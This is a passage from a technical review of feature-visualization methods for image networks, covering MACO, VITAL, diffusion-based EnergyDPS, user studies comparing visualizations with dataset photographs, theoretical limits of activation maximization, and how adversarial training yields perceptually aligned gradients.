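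The solution that Fel and colleagues propose is magnitude constrained optimization (MACO), which fixes the strength of every wave and searches only over the phases:

1. Apply the Fourier transform to a large set of photographs and average the magnitude of each wave. Call these averages r.
2. Give each wave a random phase φ.
3. Build the image x = F⁻¹(r ⊙ e^(iφ)).
4. Take a random crop, covering about a quarter of the image on average, resize it and add a little random noise.
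5. Compute the component's activation on the result, and change the phases in the direction that raises it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5. Fel and colleagues used 256 steps.

This constraint has no λ to tune. Every image in the search has the same mix of coarse and fine detail as an average photograph, so the search can't produce an image made only of fine static. The choice to optimize phase comes from research on human vision, which found that people rely more on phase than on magnitude to recognize objects.

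A linear unit shows what this does to the picture. Its weights can also be written as waves, with magnitudes |Wₖ| and phases θₖ. Up to a constant, the activation is

f = Σ rₖ|Wₖ| cos(φₖ − θₖ),

which is largest when every φₖ equals θₖ. The phases in the picture then come from the component, and the magnitudes come from photographs.

Suppose the unit's weights are ten times as strong for a fine wave as for a coarse one, while photographs contain 100 times as much of the coarse wave. With only a limit on the image's norm, the image that activates the unit most is mostly the fine wave, while the MACO image is mostly the coarse one. The MACO image arguably better shows how the unit behaves on photographs, where the coarse wave contributes ten times as much to its activation. But it doesn't show the unit's greater sensitivity to fine detail, which an attacker could exploit.

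### How well MACO works

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method and with a search over pixels, using 500 class outputs from each of three networks. They used activations in the network's intermediate layers to measure how far each visualization was from photographs of its class. For a ResNet, the distance was 1,248 for MACO, 1,837 for the Fourier method and 1,933 for pixels. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares whole sets of images using a separate network, improved much less, from 318 for the Fourier method to 313 for MACO.

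Six other classifiers recognized 82% to 97% of the MACO images made for the ResNet, compared with 20% to 64% of the Fourier images. Patterns that depend on quirks of one network's weights should not transfer this well, so MACO images seem to contain more of what different networks share.

Making the images more natural also reduced the activation they produced. On another network, a vision transformer called FlexiViT, MACO images reached an average class score of 5.1. Without the random crops and noise, the score rose to 11.7, but the images were further from photographs.

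Fel and colleagues tested with 174 participants whether the images help people predict a network's behaviour. Each participant saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and chose the one they thought would activate a class output more. Seeing MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2 to 2.5, compared with seeing no visualization. Fourier images did not significantly improve the odds.

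This test used only class outputs, so a participant who recognized the object in the visualization could choose the copy in which that object was visible. Hidden components rarely correspond to familiar objects. Fel and colleagues also caution that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation. A separate test is needed to determine whether a network processes such images as it does photographs.

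### Matching the activations of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose activations in several layers are distributed like those of 50 reference images, instead of maximizing the activation. The references are either photographs of a class or the image patches that most activate a hidden neuron.

For each channel, the program sorts the activations at all positions from lowest to highest, averages the sorted lists across the references, and penalizes the squared difference from the new image's sorted list. Suppose a channel has four positions and its reference values are 0, 0, 1 and 5. An image that repeats the pattern that most activates the channel everywhere might give 5, 5, 5 and 5, so the average squared difference would be 16.5. An image with the pattern in any one place could match the list exactly. The method therefore excludes repetition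 that doesn't occur in the references. For hidden neurons, it also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the neuron, so that the image for a beak detector doesn't include the grass behind a bird.

Görgün and colleagues measured how often the visualized network assigned the image to the intended class. They repeated this with CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text.

| Network and method | Recognized by the network itself | Recognized by CLIP |
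|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| ResNet50, MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| ResNet50, VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| ViT-L-32 (a vision transformer), Fourier | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| ViT-L-32, MACO | 24.9% | 17.5% |
| ViT-L-32, VITAL | 89.6% | 56.0% |

CLIP recognized 69.1% of the real photographs that ResNet50 classified correctly, so VITAL came close to the level of real images. However, the MACO figures are surprisingly low, given that other classifiers recognized most of the MACO images in Fel and colleagues' tests. Görgün and colleagues used smaller images and a different version of ResNet50, so part of VITAL's advantage may come from these settings.

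They also visualized 90 hidden neurons and compared the results with the 50 real images that activated each neuron most. MACO is meant to maximize the activation, but its images activated the neuron more strongly than a real image in only about 26% of these comparisons. VITAL images did so in 56%.

In a second user study, 42 participants correctly predicted the behaviour of hidden neurons 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier method. The methods are much closer by this measure than in the table.

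### Image generators and diffusion models

A learned generator, like the one that Rupprecht and colleagues used for Atari frames, is another kind of constraint. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the search adjusts a code h of 4,096 numbers, from which the generator G produces an image:

h* = argmax f(G(h)) − R(h).

Using a generator limits the search to images that the generator can produce. The results have more natural colours and more coherent objects than those of earlier methods, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that a visible feature may come from the generator instead of the network under study.

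To test whether a generator trained on normal photographs would impose normal colours on the visualizations, researchers trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels. The visualizations showed the swapped colours, so the generator had not imposed normal ones. They also searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search produced branches without birds. When they erased the bird from a real photograph, the network's caption still mentioned a bird, which confirmed that the network relied on the branch.

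Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in many small steps. They look for a distribution of images q that stays as close as possible to the distribution of natural images p, while its average activation reaches a chosen level m:

minimize KL(q‖p) subject to E_q[f(x)] ≥ m.

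KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from p. They call this the KL-minimal soft constraint, because only the average has to reach m. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βf(x)),

where β depends on m. A search with a penalty, by contrast, returns the single highest point of exp(f(x) − λR(x)). In a space with many dimensions, that point can be very unusual. The most probable image of independent random noise around mid-grey, for example, is a plain grey square, which looks like none of the noise images one would actually draw.

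Zhou and colleagues draw images from q with a method called EnergyDPS. At each step, the diffusion model estimates what the finished image will look like. The program then computes the gradient of the component's activation on that estimate and moves the unfinished image in that direction. They prove that an ideal version of the method would sample exactly from q, but it needs a correction that is generally impossible to compute, so EnergyDPS uses the gradient to approximate it.

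EnergyDPS was tested on 100 features of DINOv3, a large vision model. The features came from a transcoder, a variant of the SAE. Raters saw four images per feature and scored from 1 to 4 how clearly the images showed a shared concept. The four human raters' scores average 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for a method that searches over text prompts, although the paper's summary table gives slightly different averages. The raters disagreed widely about MACO, with one giving it an average of 1.02 and another 2.77, almost as high as that person's 2.90 for EnergyDPS.

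EnergyDPS also scored higher than MACO on QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality (0.58 against 0.42). This score is weaker evidence, because a diffusion model learns to produce natural-looking images whatever the component detects. Fel and colleagues excluded learned generators from their comparison for this reason. Zhou and colleagues describe MACO as a search over pixels, so their baseline may not be the method Fel and colleagues designed.

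The result also depends on which component is maximized. When Zhou and colleagues used EnergyDPS on 100 SAE features and 100 individual neurons, GPT-5.4 rated 74% of the features but only 28% of the neurons as interpretable. This fits the idea that SAEs separate concepts that neurons mix, at least in this model. A simpler search can also work on SAE features. In *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025), maximizing a "golf ball" feature in a ResNet-18 turned random noise into circular shapes and then into the texture of a golf ball. This is one example from a network fine-tuned on a small dataset, so it doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

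### How much of the picture comes from the constraint?

The formula for q makes the trade-off explicit. For two images A and B,

q(A)/q(B) = p(A)/p(B) × exp(β(f(A) − f(B))).

Suppose β is 1, A has an activation of 16, and B has an activation of 15. The difference in activation favours A by a factor of about 2.7. If B is 1,000 times as probable as A under the image model, the two together still favour B by a factor of about 370. When many different images activate a component almost equally, the constraint largely determines which of them the researcher sees.

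Zhou and colleagues added a second objective to EnergyDPS that rewarded images matching a text description of a great white shark. As they strengthened this objective, the pictures changed completely, while the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18. A high activation therefore does not show that a picture's content comes from the component.

The reference images in VITAL have a similar influence. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from other classes to the references, the share of visualizations that CLIP, a separate model, recognized fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. The visualized network still recognized 99.9%, so its own classifications did not reveal the change.

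Constraints can also hide real properties of a component. If a channel averages its response over all positions, an image full of repeated patterns is what activates it most. VITAL removes the repetition because photographs rarely contain it. When Görgün and colleagues weighted the activations for the "agaric" class by relevance, the mushroom's stem disappeared from the image, which they interpret as evidence that the network relies on the cap. The unweighted image is easier to recognize as a mushroom, but may be less faithful to what the network uses.

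As a precaution, researchers can repeat the search with a different constraint. When Zhou and colleagues used a diffusion model trained only on faces, the QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48. A pattern that appears with both image models is more likely to come from the component than a pattern that appears with just one. The swapped-colour test is a stronger check, because the researchers knew what an accurate visualization should show.

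### Dataset examples as the strongest constraint

Choosing the real images that activate a component most is also a constrained search. The penalty R(x) is zero for images in the dataset and infinite for all others, so noise cannot appear unless the dataset contains it. The method needs no gradient or image model. Zhou and colleagues took 4,252 seconds to scan ImageNet for one DINOv3 feature, compared with 96 seconds to generate an EnergyDPS image and 48 seconds for a MACO image. However, a single scan could record the top images for every feature.

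Top examples can be ambiguous, like the bird on the branch, or incomplete, like those for CoinRun's coin direction. The top image regions for a hidden unit described by Nguyen and colleagues were also incomplete. They suggested that the unit detected television screens, but activation maximization with a generator showed that it also detected people on the screen.

The highest activations may also show only part of what a feature responds to. Zhou and colleagues generated images for one feature at increasing levels of activation. The images at low levels showed green courts with line markings, while those at high levels showed a tennis ball in more varied surroundings. Someone who saw only the top examples might conclude that the feature detects balls and miss its response to courts. Looking at examples from the whole range of activations would help prevent this mistake.

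Dataset examples also cannot reveal a response to anything the dataset lacks, including the static that an unconstrained search would find.

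## Does a clear visualization explain how the network treats natural images?

A clear visualization helps people predict how a component will respond to photographs, but in the best-known experiments, real photographs helped them at least as much. One reason may be that the two kinds of image activate a network differently. In most layers of InceptionV1, the activations produced by visualizations of a class had little in common with those produced by photographs of that class. Mathematically, two components can also have the same visualization and still respond differently to most other images.

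### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people can use visualizations to predict the activations of hidden components. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) and nine that activated it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel strongly. The reference images were either visualizations made with the Fourier method or photographs from ImageNet.

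Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with visualizations and 92% of the time with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, 23 people chose correctly 72% of the time with visualizations and 91% with photographs. Experts on neural networks did no better than other participants. Channels picked for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than random ones.

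The task favours reference photographs because they are the same kind of image as the test photographs, so participants could match them by general appearance. Borowski and colleagues accept this because an explanation is meant to show how a network responds to natural inputs. They also took the test photographs from the two extremes of each channel's range to make the task as easy as possible, so accuracy would probably be lower for more typical photographs.

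A later experiment suggests that this kind of task inflates everyone's accuracy. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran it on two other networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the activation range, which carry almost no information about the component. Participants still scored 60.0% on a ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, apparently because they could rule out the wrong answer by its resemblance to the weakly activating references.

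This shortcut cannot fully explain the advantage of photographs. Borowski and colleagues ran one version of their experiment with a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. Photographs still did better, at 73% against about 65%.

### Covering part of a photograph

Visualizations should be better than photographs at showing what causes a component to respond. If a component responds to photographs of birds on branches, the cause could be the bird or the branch. *Feature Visualization* argues that optimization separates causes from things that merely accompany them. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task to test this.

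In one experiment, researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square patch over a different area. In one copy the patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other it left the activation as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. For example, someone who knew that the channel detects birds would choose the copy where the bird was still visible.

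Crowdworkers who saw visualizations chose correctly about 67% of the time. Those who saw photographs, or a mixture of photographs and visualizations, did about equally well, and those who saw no reference images still reached 60%. Always choosing the copy that shows more of the main object, which requires no information about the channel, scored 63%. Crowdworkers with visualizations did only about four percentage points better than that.

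Participants did not seem careless, since the two lead researchers took the same test and scored only one to six points higher. The patches all had the same size and shape, so they may have covered the important area imprecisely. That would lower accuracy in every condition, but it doesn't explain why visualizations had no clear advantage over photographs on a task about causes. Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated part of the earlier experiment online and again found photographs more helpful.

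Later studies have mostly compared visualization methods with each other. The user studies of MACO and VITAL described earlier both used the patch task, but neither paper reports how well people did with dataset photographs instead. It is therefore unclear whether the newer visualizations help as much as photographs do. The VITAL study covered only nine hidden neurons, and its trials were probably easier than those in the 2021 experiment, since accuracy with the Fourier method was about 20 points higher. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* extended the two-photograph task to more networks, including robust ones, which the next section covers.

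People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have understood a component. In their main study, Colin and colleagues showed participants a MACO image of a sparse autoencoder feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heat maps of where it responded. Participants then described the feature in words. They were most confident about DINOv2 out of six vision transformers, but their descriptions of its features agreed the least. Participants in a related task had to click where they expected a feature to respond in a new photograph, and they also did worst on DINOv2.

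### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested visualizations without asking people to interpret them. If an image made for the "cat" output explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as photographs of cats. For each layer of InceptionV1, they measured three similarities:

- s_same, between photographs of the same class, such as two cats
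- s_diff, between photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane
- s_vis, between photographs of a class and visualizations of that class

The measure was Spearman's correlation, which compares how two images rank all the activations in a layer. They then put the results on a common scale:

normalized similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

A normalized similarity of 1 means a cat visualization resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other. A value of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does. For example, if s_same were 0.30, s_diff 0.20 and s_vis 0.21, the normalized similarity would be 0.1.

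They used class outputs because it is clear what each one should detect. They used the Fourier method to make ten visualizations for each of ten random classes. The normalized similarity stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and then rose. Two other similarity measures gave the same overall result.

The low similarity in early layers is not surprising, since a visualization can have unusual colours and textures and still show a cat. The middle layers are more important because they respond to parts of objects. If the network recognized paws and ears in the visualization, these layers should have responded to them as they do in photographs.

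The later rise is weaker evidence of success than it looks, because the search directly raises the class score, and so activations close to the output have to become more like those of a correctly classified photograph. Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar activations in late layers do not show that the network reached them in the same way. The result fits the earlier explanations of noise, in which a search can raise an activation by combining many weak influences that rarely occur together in photographs. The images in this experiment came from a constrained search, so making a visualization more recognizable does not necessarily remove those influences.

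### Could something else explain the low similarity?

Visualizations are unusual images, and a network might process any unusual image differently. To check this, Geirhos and colleagues measured how similarly photographs activate the network within two other datasets. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for classifiers, and NINCO contains only objects from outside those classes. In both datasets, two photographs of the same class activated the network much more similarly than a visualization and an ImageNet photograph did, except in the last few layers. A moderate change in the kind of photograph therefore does not explain the result, though visualizations may differ from ImageNet photographs far more than either dataset does.

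The position of objects could also affect the score. The comparison treats the same channel at two places in the image as two separate values, and the largest layer has 802,816 such values. Photographs often have an object near the middle, while a visualization may repeat fur or paws across the whole image. The visualization could then activate the same channels as the photographs but at different positions, and receive a low score. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would show how much position matters.

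The experiment also covered only one network and one visualization method. MACO images might do better, since their activations in intermediate layers were closer to those of photographs. VITAL images would probably do better too, but partly because the method explicitly matches the activations of photographs.

Even a perfect score would not prove that a visualization is correct. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic visualization of a cow on grass would activate the network much like a photograph and pass the test, but a viewer might conclude that the unit detects cows. This risk is greatest when an image generator is used to make the visualization realistic. Dataset examples pass the test automatically because they are photographs, and they can mislead in the same way.

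### Two components with the same extremes

A different problem arises even if the search works perfectly. Geirhos and colleagues asked how well someone could predict a component's response to any other input, given the input that activates it most, the input that activates it least, and the activations those two inputs produce.

Consider a component with one input x between 0 and 1, which could be the strength of a striped pattern in an image. Here are two possible functions:

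f(x) = 0.04x + 1.92 ReLU(x − 0.5)

g(x) = 1.96x − 1.92 ReLU(x − 0.5).

Both are simple enough for a tiny neural network to compute. Their values are as follows.

| Strength of the stripes, x | f(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Activation maximization gives the same result for f and g, an image with the strongest possible stripes and an activation of 1. Minimization also gives the same result for both. But f hardly responds to stripes of medium strength, while g responds to them almost fully. Someone who knows only the extremes cannot tell which component they have, and any prediction they make for x = 0.5 will be wrong by at least 0.48 for one of the two.

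Geirhos and colleagues also prove a more general theorem about predicting a component's activations from its largest and smallest activations, f_max and f_min. Always guessing the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, gives an error of at most half the range, and no other method that uses only the extremes can guarantee a smaller error. For any such method and any component, there is another possible component with the same extremes for which the method is wrong by at least half the range at some input. This holds for neural networks in general, and even for functions that only rise or only fall. The extremes don't even guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

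Convex functions, whose graphs never bend downwards, are more restricted. If such a function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, it can never go above the straight line joining those points. Geirhos and colleagues prove that the worst error is still at least a quarter of the range, and it can come close to half. For example, a convex function can stay near 0 until x = 0.99 and then rise to 1, while the straight line, which is also convex, has already reached 0.99 at that point. Any prediction there will be wrong by nearly 0.5 for one of the two functions.

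The problem can occur even for linear units. Suppose a unit has two pixels as inputs, each between 0 and 1, and consider these two possibilities:

f = 0.98x₁ − 0.02x₂ + 0.02

g = 0.02x₁ − 0.98x₂ + 0.98.

The functions f and g are both largest when the first pixel is 1 and the second is 0, and smallest when the values are swapped. But when both pixels are 1, f is 0.98 and g is 0.02. Maximizing either function pushes every pixel to one end of its allowed range, so the visualization shows the sign of each weight but not its size.

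The two units would have clearly different visualizations if the search limited the length of the whole image instead of the value of each pixel. The best image would then be a rescaled copy of the weights, as in the first-layer example at the start of this report. Geirhos and colleagues also note that a penalty on the image could make prediction reliable for linear functions. At least in this simple case, constraints can therefore reveal information about a component as well as hide it.

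### Is prediction at every input too strict a test?

The theorem uses the largest error over all possible inputs, including images nobody will ever show the network. A researcher usually wants to know how a component responds to photographs, and could understand that well enough while being wrong about some strange arrangement of pixels. The theorem also covers every function a network could compute, although training may produce some far more often than others.

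Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case and that people use the word "understand" in different ways. But they argue that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which ordinary training could easily produce. How often it does so is unknown, and finding out would require knowing much more about which functions networks learn from real data.

The experiments with people partly support the objection. Participants chose correctly between two photographs 82% of the time, so they had learned something from the visualizations, even if part of that accuracy came from ruling out the wrong answer. Geirhos and colleagues say this does not contradict the theorem, because a person's guesses can happen to suit a particular component. The same person would do badly on another component with the same extremes, and can't know in advance which one they have. The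 argument is mathematically correct, but the participants' success suggests that misleading cases are not typical, at least for photographs at the extremes of a channel's range.

Geirhos and colleagues explain that the theorem applies to the few dataset photographs that activate a component most, as well as to visualizations, since two functions can share their highest points and differ everywhere else. Examples from the whole range of activations would help more, because they would show the difference between f and g in the table above.

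The theory suggests that simpler components should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1 that people had already tried to interpret in earlier experiments. Starting from photographs that strongly activated a unit, they ran gradient ascent and measured how sharply its direction changed. Units whose direction changed less over the first few steps tended to be easier for people to interpret (a correlation of −0.36 between the angle of change and interpretability scores). However, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line had no relationship with interpretability, and the researchers call their evidence preliminary.

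They advise using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a conclusion about it, and always combining them with other methods such as dataset examples. For example, the visualization of the "car" probe described earlier suggested that the probe relied on a car's surroundings, which the researchers then tested with real photographs. Caution is especially important when someone else supplies the model, because its owner can deliberately alter the visualizations while barely changing how the model treats natural images.

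### Components that change slowly

The theorem has an exception that could apply to robust models. A function's Lipschitz constant L limits how fast it can change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × (the largest difference between x and x′ in any pixel).

Suppose again that a component's activation is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, but now we also know that L = 1.2. The activation at x = 0.5 can be at most 0.6, because it can rise by at most 0.6 between x = 0 and x = 0.5. It must also be at least 0.4, because it can rise by at most another 0.6 by x = 1. A guess of 0.5 is wrong by at most 0.1, and equally good predictions are possible at every other input. With L = 2, the activation at x = 0.5 could be anything from 0 to 1, and the extremes again give no better guarantee than the midpoint.

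Robustness and a small Lipschitz constant both limit how much a small perturbation can change the output. But the exception requires a very small constant, less than twice the component's range when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A change of 4/255 to every pixel, a common budget in adversarial training, could then move the activation by at most about 3% of that range. The requirement also applies to every possible image, whereas adversarial training only tests perturbations around the training images. A robust model may therefore come closer to the exception than a standard one without meeting it.

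Geirhos and colleagues also examined visualizations of a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with this budget. They used a small classifier trained to distinguish photographs from visualizations of a standard InceptionV1. Without retraining, it distinguished photographs from the robust network's visualizations with 99.19% accuracy. Adversarial training had therefore not made the visualizations look like natural images.

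This result concerns how the images look, not how the ResNet-50 processes them. The classifier might rely on colours or textures that have little effect on the network's hidden layers. The layer-by-layer comparison would be a better test, but Geirhos and colleagues describe it only for the standard InceptionV1.

Visualizations usually activate a standard network's units far more strongly than any photograph does. In the robust ResNet-50, the two ranges of activation were closer. For some units, certain photographs produced slightly higher activations than the visualization, so the search had not found the true maximum.

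## Does adversarial training make image models easier to read?

Adversarial training makes activation maximization work much better on image classifiers. Plain gradient ascent on an adversarially trained, or robust, model produces recognizable patterns, and the gradient at a single photograph looks cleaner too. It is less clear whether this helps people understand the model. In a large study, people found visualizations of a robust network more useful than those of an ordinary one, but real photographs were more useful than either. Adversarial training also makes the network less accurate, and the result is a different network from the one the researcher wanted to understand.

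### Plain gradient ascent on two networks

Engstrom and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "insect". For each dataset, they compared a standard network with an adversarially trained one. The training attack took seven gradient steps and could move an image by an L2 distance of at most 3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, a change of that size would alter each value by about 2/255, which is too little to see.

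They then visualized components of the last hidden layer with 200 steps of gradient ascent, each of size 1. They used no penalty, blurring or random transformations. The image had to stay within a distance of 1,000 from its starting point, but this limit had no effect because even a black image and a white one are only 388 apart.

Each search began from a different photograph or from noise. On the standard network, the result often still looked like the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to identify. On the robust network, a component produced the same concept from every starting image. For example, one component added stripes to every starting image, and another added red limbs. The test photographs that activated a component most also contained its concept, so the patterns were not just a product of the search.

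The standard and robust networks had the same strides and pooling, so the network's layout alone cannot cause the unreadable images, although it may contribute to them. Engstrom and colleagues also visualized VGG16, a standard network known for its relatively clear visualizations, using random shifts and rotations to constrain the images. These images were still harder to recognize than the unconstrained ones from the robust network.

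A related experiment provides a measurement as well as pictures. Like the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues described earlier, it adjusts one photograph, x₁, to match the last-hidden-layer activations, R, of another, x₂. The search minimizes

‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖.

The result tends to look like x₁ in a standard network, but in the robust network it came to resemble x₂, even when x₂ showed an object from a class outside the training data. Engstrom and colleagues also repeated the search with limits on the length of δ. A small change brought the standard network's activations close to the target, while the robust network needed a change far larger than the limit used in its adversarial training. They judged the visualizations by eye and did not test whether other people could interpret them.

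### Why removing fragile directions helps

The simplest explanation starts from a linear component, f(x) = w·x. An attack of total length ε can raise its activation by ε‖w‖. An attack that changes each pixel by at most ε can raise it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training therefore penalizes large weights, so a direction keeps a large weight only if it helps enough with classification.

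In an earlier example, the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (50, −49) gave identical outputs because the two pixels were equal in every training image. An attack that changes each pixel by ε can raise the output by ε with the first pair of weights and by 99ε with the second. Adversarial training therefore favours the first pair, which doesn't produce static in a visualization.

In the other example, measurements A and B separated the classes equally well, but in the target class A averaged 1 and B averaged 0.05. The standard classifier's gradient was 20 times as large for B as for A, so gradient ascent pushed B far beyond its normal range and barely changed A.

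Now suppose an attacker can change the measurements by a total length of 0.5. If the data are normally distributed and the classes equally common, the classifier that performs best under attack has a gradient only a tenth as large for B as for A. A step of length 1 from the midpoint takes A to about 1, its average in the target class, and B to about 0.1, one standard deviation above its average, so the new point looks like a typical member of the class. Accuracy under attack rises from almost 0% to 69%, but accuracy on unaltered data falls from 92% to 84% because the classifier makes little use of B, even though B is informative.

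Adversarial training limits only the final loss, so its effect on hidden components is less clear. A hidden component could remain fragile if its changes had little effect on later layers. Allen-Zhu and Li's theory of "dense mixtures" and the sparse autoencoder results on robust ResNets, both discussed earlier, are possible accounts of what changes inside the network.

### Cleaner gradients at a single photograph

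Researchers have studied the effect most closely in saliency maps. A saliency map displays the gradient ∇f(x) at one photograph as an image, where f is usually the score of the predicted class. It shows how strongly the score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. If activation maximization starts from that photograph, its first step follows the same gradient, so any noise in the saliency map is also added to the visualization.

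Saliency maps from standard networks tend to look like static with little relation to the photograph, while those from robust networks often show the object's outline and parts. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that gradient ascent also produces images resembling the target class on classifiers made robust by randomized smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of the input. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) extends the finding to networks that label regions of an image instead of the whole image.

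The usual name for this, "perceptually aligned gradients", covers more than one phenomenon. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, distinguish a gradient that highlights the important parts of a photograph from one that leads to a picture of the class when followed for many steps. Feature visualization depends on the second kind, but most of the proposed explanations are about the first.

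### Does the gradient resemble the photograph?

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain the cleaner maps through the distance between a photograph and the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. For a linear classifier with two classes and score w·x, this distance is

|w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ |cos δ|,

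where δ is the angle between the photograph and the gradient. A photograph of length 100 is only 0.17 from the boundary if the angle is 89.9 degrees, but 3.5 from it if the angle is 88 degrees. A more robust linear classifier must therefore have a gradient that looks more like the photograph.

Etmann and colleagues tested this on deep networks, varying robustness by penalizing the size of the loss gradient during training instead of using adversarial training. On ImageNet, the median similarity between photographs and their gradients rose with the median robustness of the network. Within a single network, though, photographs further from the decision boundary were not visibly more similar to their gradients. Distance from the boundary and similarity to the gradient were closely related for handwritten digits, where the network behaved more like a linear one.

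This account doesn't explain the results when the search starts from noise. If robustness only made gradients resemble the input, the gradient at a noisy image would look like noise. Engstrom and colleagues got stripes and limbs from such images, so something else must determine the direction of the search.

### Does it point towards other natural images?

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) propose in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* that adversarial training keeps gradients close to the directions in which natural images vary. They trained a generative network to compress and reconstruct images, then measured how far each adversarial example was from its reconstruction. The distance was smaller for adversarially trained networks on all three datasets, and it fell further when training used stronger attacks. A generative network may reproduce any fine noise poorly, so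 part of this difference could arise simply because the adversarial examples for those networks are smoother.

Kim and colleagues conjecture that a standard network's decision boundary tilts along directions in which the data vary little. A small step in such a direction crosses the boundary but leaves the range of natural images. They propose that adversarial training removes the tilt, so crossing the boundary requires a step towards real examples of the other class. The classifier with measurements A and B behaves this way, and Kim and colleagues illustrate their conjecture with a similar two-dimensional dataset.

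Srinivas and colleagues make this idea more precise by proving that, for very small random changes, a gradient lies mostly along natural directions exactly when the model is much less sensitive to changes in unnatural ones. They suggest that robust training produces this difference because penalizing sensitivity to unnatural changes barely affects performance on real data and doesn't make the classes harder to tell apart, as penalizing sensitivity to natural changes would. They have not rigorously proved this explanation for deep networks.

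Their experiments support this claim over a limited range. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR10 with several methods and used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate which changes to an image were natural. Moderate robust training lowered sensitivity to unnatural changes and left sensitivity to natural ones roughly constant. Stronger training lowered both, and accuracy fell steeply.

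Researchers measured how natural the gradients looked by comparing them with the direction in which a diffusion model would change an image to make it more probable. The similarity peaked at an intermediate level of robustness and then declined. A more robust network is therefore not always easier to interpret, and the best training budget may be below the largest one a developer could use.

### Other properties of robust gradients

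*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) is about whether a gradient describes the nearest decision boundary. A ReLU network is linear within small regions, so the gradient at a photograph may describe a flat surface that isn't part of a nearby boundary. In a robust network the gradient changes more slowly, so the gradient at the photograph is closer to the one at the boundary.

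Wang and colleagues compared the two gradients for 1,500 ImageNet photographs. The average distance between them was 8.48 for a standard ResNet-50 and 0.41 for one trained against attacks of total length 3. Robust networks also tend to have smaller gradients, which can reduce this distance without making the directions more similar. But the share of attribution that fell inside a box around the object also rose, from 47% to 60%. They note that their analysis doesn't cover feature visualization.

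A newer explanation concerns how many pixels a saliency map highlights. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, study training against attacks that limit the change to each pixel separately. They analyse a close variant of adversarial training for two-layer ReLU networks with two classes. As the data and the network grow and the attack budget shrinks at suitable rates, training approaches a classifier that has the lowest possible loss and, among those classifiers, minimizes

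E‖∇f(x)‖₁ + αC(f).

Here ‖∇f(x)‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, C(f) measures complexity through the size of the weights, and α balances the two.

Penalizing the gradient's absolute values tends to concentrate it on a few pixels. Suppose two pixels indicate the same object, with signals of 1 and 0.9, and a component's weighted sum of those signals must equal 1. Giving the stronger pixel a weight of 1 and ignoring the other minimizes the sum of absolute weights, whereas minimizing the Euclidean length of the weights uses both pixels, with weights of about 0.55 and 0.50.

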